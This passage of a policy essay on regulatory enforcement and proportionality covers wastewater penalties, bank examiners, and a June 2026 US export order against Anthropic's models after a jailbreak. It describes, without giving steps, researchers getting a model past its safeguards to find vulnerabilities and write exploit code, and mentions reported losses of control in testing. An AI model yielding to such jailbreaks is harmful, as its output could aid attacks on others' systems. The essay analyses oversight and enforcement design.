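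Kang and Silveira studied California's wastewater plants from 2000 to 2014 to see whether officials use their freedom over penalties sensibly. Plants with similar violations often received different penalties. Most of the variation in how strictly regulators punished plants reflected differences in what compliance cost each plant. Differences in regulators' preferences mattered less, since the variation would have fallen by only 11% if every plant had faced a regulator with the same preferences.

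A single penalty schedule for all plants would have reduced violations by about 6% on average and raised total penalties. But plants that posed a high threat to water quality would have committed more violations.

Officials who adjust penalties sensibly may still be too lenient with everyone. Kang and Silveira also modeled a regulator who cared a great deal about water quality and faced very little burden in punishing violators. In the model, violations fell by half and penalties rose 77%. They treat that drop in violations as the most that officials' lack of concern might explain, since nobody knows how much the public would want officials to care.

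California also offers some evidence on when to limit officials' discretion. Since 2000 its water regulators have had to charge at least $3,000 for certain violations, which have included late reports since 2004. Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?*, found that the policy was associated with fewer violations that are cheap to prevent, such as late reports. It seemed to have much less effect on many kinds of pollution, because the equipment needed to prevent them can cost far more than the fines. A fixed penalty works well for a duty that is easy to check and cheap to meet, and it leaves officials more time for harder cases.

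### Two examiners for the same bank

Regulators' leniency is usually hard to compare because they oversee different companies. American banking is a rare exception. Since the 1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank. Because the schedule is fixed, federal examiners could not have been arriving only when banks were in trouble. Three of the economists who worked on the paper also wrote the study of bank regulators' careers discussed earlier.

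American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes a study of banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. In a 2013 version of the study, the gap was largest for ratings of management quality, which leave the most room for judgment.

States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and banks that received especially lenient state ratings were more likely to fail later. This doesn't prove that the stricter examiners were right. A weak local economy could cause both leniency and failures, which would explain part of the pattern across states.

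State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. The 2013 version found no evidence that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. But an earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), listed capture by industry as a partial explanation, so the examiners' motives are less certain than the difference in ratings.

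*Enforcement Principles and Environmental Agencies* found a similar gap in 6,048 penalties for hazardous waste violations, with states typically imposing much lower penalties than the federal government. Penalties tended to vary with the party make-up of elected officials, but typically not with the influence of organized interest groups. Unlike the bank study, this study typically found no link between penalties and agencies' sensitivity to economic conditions, so the reasons for state leniency may differ between fields.

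### What makes enforcement proportionate

Gujarat's inspectors and California's water officials made good use of what they knew about individual plants, which is an argument for leaving decisions to people close to the companies. But state bank examiners were close to the banks too, and they seem to have let the local economy influence their ratings. The best arrangement may be to let local officials decide and have outsiders regularly judge a sample of the same cases. The bank rotation shows that such checks can find inconsistencies nobody would otherwise see, but state examiners went on reversing federal downgrades, so the checks may not correct them.

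Graduated penalties have fairly strong support, as long as the company can fix the first violation before it does serious harm.

The case for publishing the reasons for enforcement decisions rests more on argument than on measurement. Valerie Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), in its account of the pyramid, calls for "fully explained disapproval", because a company cannot correct its behavior if it doesn't know what the agency objects to. Published reasons also let other companies predict how officials will treat them, and let critics compare cases. The closest thing to a test was in the mid-2000s, when California made information about water violations easier for the public to find. Penalties rose and violations fell, but the state also introduced a new computer system and an office to support enforcement, so publicity may have contributed little.

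### A few developers and very few accidents

The agencies in these studies could learn from experience because injuries and pollution happen every week, but a frontier AI regulator will have very little experience to learn from. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident every year. The chance of ten years without one is about 61%. If excellent enforcement halved the risk, that chance would rise to 78%. Ten years without an accident would therefore be almost no evidence of whether enforcement was working. Even with more than 13,000 workplaces, the federal study could barely detect the effect of inspections on ordinary injuries.

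Near misses would give regulators more evidence. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing, enough to look for patterns in what went wrong. The number of reported events alone would be a poor measure of safety, because a company that stopped looking for them would appear to improve. Officials would also have to check how thoroughly each developer looked.

With so few developers, an agency can examine all of them, but it still has to choose what to check at each one. It could use what it knows to pick the most worrying tests and draw a few others at random. Not announcing the selection in advance would help, because a developer that knew which safety test officials would repeat could prepare for that one. Agarwal and colleagues found signs that banks tidied up their accounts as a federal examination approached.

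A frontier regulator also deals with the same companies repeatedly, which should make tit for tat work well. But being first to release a much better model might be worth billions of dollars, so a developer could decide to break the rules once and cooperate afterwards. And a gentle first response is no use if the first breach causes a catastrophe. Officials would have to start higher up the enforcement pyramid when a breach could cause serious and irreversible harm, and keep persuasion for problems that leave time to correct them.

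Most of the new laws provide only part of a pyramid. New York and Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but a large developer could ignore penalties of that size. California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state order an emergency shutdown. If the maximum penalty stayed at $1 million, the state would have little between a small fine and a drastic order, apart from lawsuits under older laws. The European Commission's powers come closer to a full pyramid, rising from requests for information to binding promises, large fines and the withdrawal of a model.

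The three states have nearly identical laws covering the same developers, so from 2027 they could run a check much like the bank study. Each office could classify the same incident independently before comparing answers. If California considered a break-in too minor to report and New York disagreed, they would learn that the wording was unclear or that one office was too lenient. If they published their reasons, developers would know what to report next time. A fixed penalty would suit late incident reports and missing summaries, but not cases where officials must judge whether a test for loss of control was good enough.

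Blame can also affect how officials punish companies. Before a serious accident, the loudest complaints will probably come from companies whose products officials delay. Afterwards, they will come from everyone else. Scholz warns that agencies under such pressure tend to crack down on all companies, including those that had cooperated. That would punish careful developers for someone else's accident and teach them that cooperating brings no benefit. An agency could make this less likely by announcing, before anyone knows which company will be involved, how it will respond to each kind of breach.

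## Political orders, court review and the test of proportionality

In June 2026, the Commerce Department learned of a flaw in a frontier model's safeguards. No US agency had announced how it would respond to such a flaw. The department had no frontier AI statute to enforce, so it used export-control law, which governs what Americans may send abroad. Its order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone, including Americans. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, a week after one of Anthropic's customers sued. A political order can be far too harsh even without industry influence. Courts are the usual protection against such orders, but they can also delay good ones.

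### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to anyone and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

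Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

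At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before it gave either of two models to any foreign national anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours.

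Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of going to court. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but the government knew exactly who would be using it.

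On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government early access to future models and computing power to test them. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

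### What each side says

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no facts to support this.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he described as enabling a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

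Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

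In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but don't have to approve such letters. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

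When a lawmaker asked who had done that evaluation, Kessler named the federal center that tests frontier models. Anthropic says researchers from that center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order is harder to justify, though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

| Point | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick required a license for all foreign nationals | Two news agencies saw the letter, and Anthropic confirmed the order | Documented |
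| No interagency review took place | Kessler's testimony | Documented |
| A jailbreak prompted the order | Anthropic and Sacks both say so; Anthropic names Amazon's researchers | Agreed, except on how serious it was |
| Jassy warned the White House | Wall Street Journal | Reported, not confirmed |
| Officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 | Sacks | One side's claim |
| The government had approved Fable 5's release | A person close to Anthropic, speaking to Reuters | Reported, from an anonymous source |
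| The order was political punishment | Timing and an official's comments | Suspicion |

The suspicion comes from an earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February and March for refusing to drop limits on the military use of its models. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Sacks had said weeks earlier that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as an earlier version of Mythos, and had applauded OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 widely. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way.

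But later that month, officials asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not their only target. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which makes a plot to hurt a rival unlikely. Real alarm and old hostility may both have played a part, but without published reasons, outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce had often used "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to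 the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

When someone in Canada uses Fable 5, they send a question and receive an answer over the internet, while the model stays on its servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated this kind of remote software access as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

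The government could reply that a foreign lab can train a copy of a model on its answers, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. When a company shares software with a foreigner inside the United States, the regulations control the human-readable source code but not the version a computer runs, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from that version. Rozenshtein sees a better argument in the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop or use controlled items. Working attack code might qualify. But this argument would more easily justify controlling dangerous answers than banning every use of the model.

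Until 2024, American judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Congress can still expressly leave a question to the agency. Under this rule, Commerce would have had trouble defending a new interpretation that conflicted with three of its own opinions.

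*Loper Bright* also weakens agencies that stretch an old law for a good reason. If officials discovered a real danger that no statute clearly mentions, a developer could argue that the agency has no power over it, and a judge would not have to defer to the agency's reading of the law. Legislators can avoid some of these disputes by delegating authority explicitly. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires the new Under Secretary to define by regulation when a change to a model is large enough to require a new report.

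### The exemption for export controls

A court might never have reached these arguments in Anthropic's case. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue federal agencies over unlawful or arbitrary decisions, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the provisions that allow these suits and from the usual duty to take public comments.

A company can still argue that officials broke the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist over forced labor. Because of the exemption, Esquel had to show an extreme legal error, not just an ordinary mistake about the statute.

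Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued over the Anthropic order in the same city on June 23, asking a judge to vacate it (The Next Web, 2026). It would have to meet the same test. After Lutnick withdrew the controls, a judge also had much less to decide.

One reason for the exemption is that export officials often rely on secret intelligence. Another is that a public comment period would give a buyer time to take delivery. These reasons apply more strongly to a shipment of chips than to a product already in public use, whose safeguards outside experts can test.

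### What a test of arbitrariness would have asked

The leading American case on arbitrary agency decisions, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), involved the weakening of a safety rule. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to install mostly detachable belts, and officials doubted that these would save many lives. The Supreme Court held the decision arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags. Under the ruling, an agency must look at the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice.

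If that test had applied to the June order, Commerce would have had to explain why this jailbreak was more dangerous than what other models could already do, and why it banned users in every country when the regulation it cited concerns only a few. On June 18 four members of Congress, including Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, put similar questions to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the law on emerging technologies requires. Kessler's answer about is-informed letters does not settle whether it had, because Lutnick had relied on both powers.

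The ruling on the Pentagon's blacklist shows that a court can examine the government's evidence when no exemption prevents it. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, the judge reviewed the evidence that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk". All of the government's reasoning was in a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government first claimed that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery, then backed away from this claim. Its remaining reason was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press.

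The court held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and acted arbitrarily. It accepted that judges should defer to officials on national security and that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. But the officials' behavior did not match their stated fear. Days before the blacklisting, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and afterwards his department kept negotiating a contract with it.

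That judgment came six months after the blacklisting. Courts can issue temporary orders much sooner, but a company facing a similar decision under export-control law might get no review of the evidence.

Court review also works better against over-enforcement than under-enforcement. A developer can sue over an order it considers too harsh, but the people at risk can do little if officials issue no order. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Under *State Farm*, people can challenge the formal repeal of a safety rule, but they can seldom challenge officials who leave the rule in place and ignore breaches.

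### Proportionality under EU law

EU courts ask whether a measure was proportionate. It must be suitable for its purpose, necessary (no milder measure would have worked as well), and not excessive compared with what it achieves. EU law did not bind Lutnick, but suppose the European Commission had issued the same order under the AI Act.

The order was suitable if the jailbreak gave foreign spies abilities they could not get elsewhere. If GPT-5.5 and several older models could do the same things, as Anthropic says, the order achieved little. The Commission might reply that the first jailbreak suggested worse ones would follow, and that the safeguards were blocking access to Mythos-level hacking skills. That fear is reasonable, so a court would probably find the order suitable.

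Necessity is harder to show, because the Commission could have restricted users in the countries it was worried about, or described the flaw and set a deadline of a few days to fix it. Anthropic fixed it within 18 days, and the ban on its foreign employees may have slowed the work, as Rozenshtein warned it could. If, as Sacks claims, Anthropic had already refused to fix the problem, it has less reason to complain that nobody tried a milder step. But even a refusal would not explain why the ban had to cover approved users of Mythos 5 in allied countries.

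A court would judge whether the order was excessive by comparing the harm it caused with the danger it removed. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom used it to find and repair security flaws. The EU lost access to Mythos within days of being offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Americans lost access too, although the order did not require it, because Anthropic had no safe way to keep serving them at such short notice. On the public evidence, the order would probably fail the necessity test and might well be excessive too, though secret evidence of an attack in preparation could change that.

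European courts let officials act before harm is proven. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although its own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued. The court refused to suspend the ban during the case and ruled against Pfizer in 2002, holding that officials may act under scientific uncertainty if the risk is more than hypothetical. A proportionality test can therefore allow precautionary action, as long as judges don't require officials to try every milder option first.

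EU law, like American law, treats national security as a special case. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. But the Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

### Can an independent agency resist a president?

One traditional way to protect an agency from political direction is to bar the president from firing its leaders over a disagreement. The Supreme Court largely ruled this out for federal agencies on June 29, 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls.

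In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect them from such removal. The majority reasoned that officials who write rules, enforce laws and decide cases exercise the president's own power and must answer to him, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026). The dissenters replied that 140 years of practice supported Congress.

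On the same day, the Court voted five to four against letting the president remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continued. It treated the central bank as an exception because of a long tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics. An AI safety commission would have no such history. The Court did not define every exception, so Congress could still try to protect the commission's members from removal, but a company that disliked the commission's decisions could readily argue that the protection was unconstitutional.

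The FRONTIER Act gives its emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss. This makes an elected president responsible for the decision, which is an advantage in an emergency, but nobody inside the department could safely refuse a political order. The remaining federal protections are procedural, such as written reasons, notice to Congress and court review. State attorneys general offer some independence because a president can't remove them, though they have their own political ambitions.

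### Two ways to block a dangerous model

The main difference between the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the court orders in Anthropic's draft bill is that a judge becomes involved after the model goes offline under the House text of the Act, but before it goes offline under the draft, as Hashim describes it.

| | Export order of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
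| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge |
| Evidence | No facts in the letter | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | A detailed case from Commerce, which the judge weighs "without deference" |
| Speed | Immediate | Immediate once served; the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent | Depends on the court |
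| Harms to be weighed | None stated | Catastrophic risk only | Must include the harm that blocking would do to the developer, users and the public |
| Court review | Very limited | After a final order | Before any order |

Neither bill explicitly tells the decision-maker to weigh the harm of blocking a model against the harm of leaving it available. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act does not mention the harm a shutdown would do to users, although the Secretary may limit an order to certain users or uses. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that Anthropic's draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce would presumably describe that harm when it made its case, but the draft's list mentions only the harm of blocking, which could push a cautious judge toward refusing to block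 the model.

The FRONTIER Act would have improved on the June order. The Secretary would have had to describe the dangerous practices, any correction that would remove the danger, and the conditions for lifting the order. Congress would have received a copy within three days. At a hearing, Anthropic could have seen the information the Secretary relied on.

But the bill would not have guaranteed an earlier court ruling. It gives a developer ten days to request a hearing and the Secretary another 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order can last 45 days, and no court may suspend it before a final order replaces it. The June episode, by comparison, lasted 18 days. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, perhaps no judge would ever review it.

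The bill lets courts hear claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether they could hear a claim from a developer who accepts the power but says a particular order punished it for criticizing the government, as the Pentagon's blacklist did.

Officials might also avoid the new procedure. The bill makes it the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's stated reason was the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could give the same reason, argue that the clause does not apply, and send another export-control letter. A developer could answer that the real reason was catastrophic risk, but would then have to prove the secretary's motive.

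### Acting first or asking a judge first

The case for blocking a model before a court rules depends on how much damage could happen while the judge considers the evidence. Suppose officials learn of a new jailbreak and think there is a 10% chance that it is serious. If it is, attackers will do $500 million of damage a day until someone blocks the model. Blocking costs users $20 million a day. Over a ten-day court case, leaving the model available has an expected cost of $500 million, while blocking it costs $200 million, so officials should block it at once. The two costs would be equal if the chance were 4%. At 2%, the expected damage would fall to $100 million, and officials should wait for the judge.

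Officials will seldom know such a probability. But they have reason to act first when the possible harm is as serious as a stolen power-grid password or a recipe for a pathogen, because a shutdown can be reversed and those harms cannot. Acting first also makes quick review more valuable. In the first example, there is a 90% chance that the shutdown is unnecessary, in which case it costs $200 million if a judge ends it after ten days and $900 million if it runs for 45 days.

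The argument for asking a judge first is that review afterwards may never happen. A company that depends on the government's goodwill has good reason to settle, as Anthropic did while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials can then use the threat alone to get concessions that no statute requires, without anyone testing their evidence. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review process that the June 2 executive order created.

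### How developers can use the same checks to delay

Whichever side is better off while a court case is pending has a reason to prolong it. Under Anthropic's draft, a model would presumably stay available until the judge ruled. If the model earned $25 million a week, prolonging the case by eight weeks would bring the developer another $200 million, which it could use to hire more expert witnesses. The judge would have to decide every technical question afresh, often on evidence that the developer knows far better than the government does. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stays blocked during the case, so the developer wants a quick decision and officials lose little by waiting.

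A company can also use each legal test to contest an order. If an order must be necessary, the company can keep proposing milder measures for officials to consider, much as the court in the asbestos case required the EPA to consider each less burdensome option. If officials must answer every serious objection, the company can submit hundreds. If judges decide what the statute means, a developer can make a small change to its model and argue that the order no longer covers it.

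*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how the US auto safety agency turned away from writing new standards and toward recalling defective cars after courts began to examine its rules closely. Judges accepted recalls more readily, but recalls deal with a fault after the cars are on the road, so the agency gave up much of its power to prevent accidents. *State Farm* was a win for safety, but by then officials had spent more than a decade proposing, delaying and withdrawing the airbag rule. The replacement rule did not cover all new cars until the 1990 model year.

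The FRONTIER Act blocks some of these tactics. A lawsuit does not suspend an order, and the court must set a schedule within ten days. An order normally covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. A developer that asks again for the order to be lifted must present new facts. Under EU law, a court challenge likewise does not suspend the Commission's decisions unless a judge orders a suspension.

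These provisions would be easier to defend if a judge could review a provisional order within a week, while it stayed in force. The government would have to show only that it had real evidence of a serious danger and that no obvious milder step would be enough. That standard would have been easy to meet in June 2026 if the jailbreak was as grave as Sacks said, and the model would have stayed offline while officials made their case.
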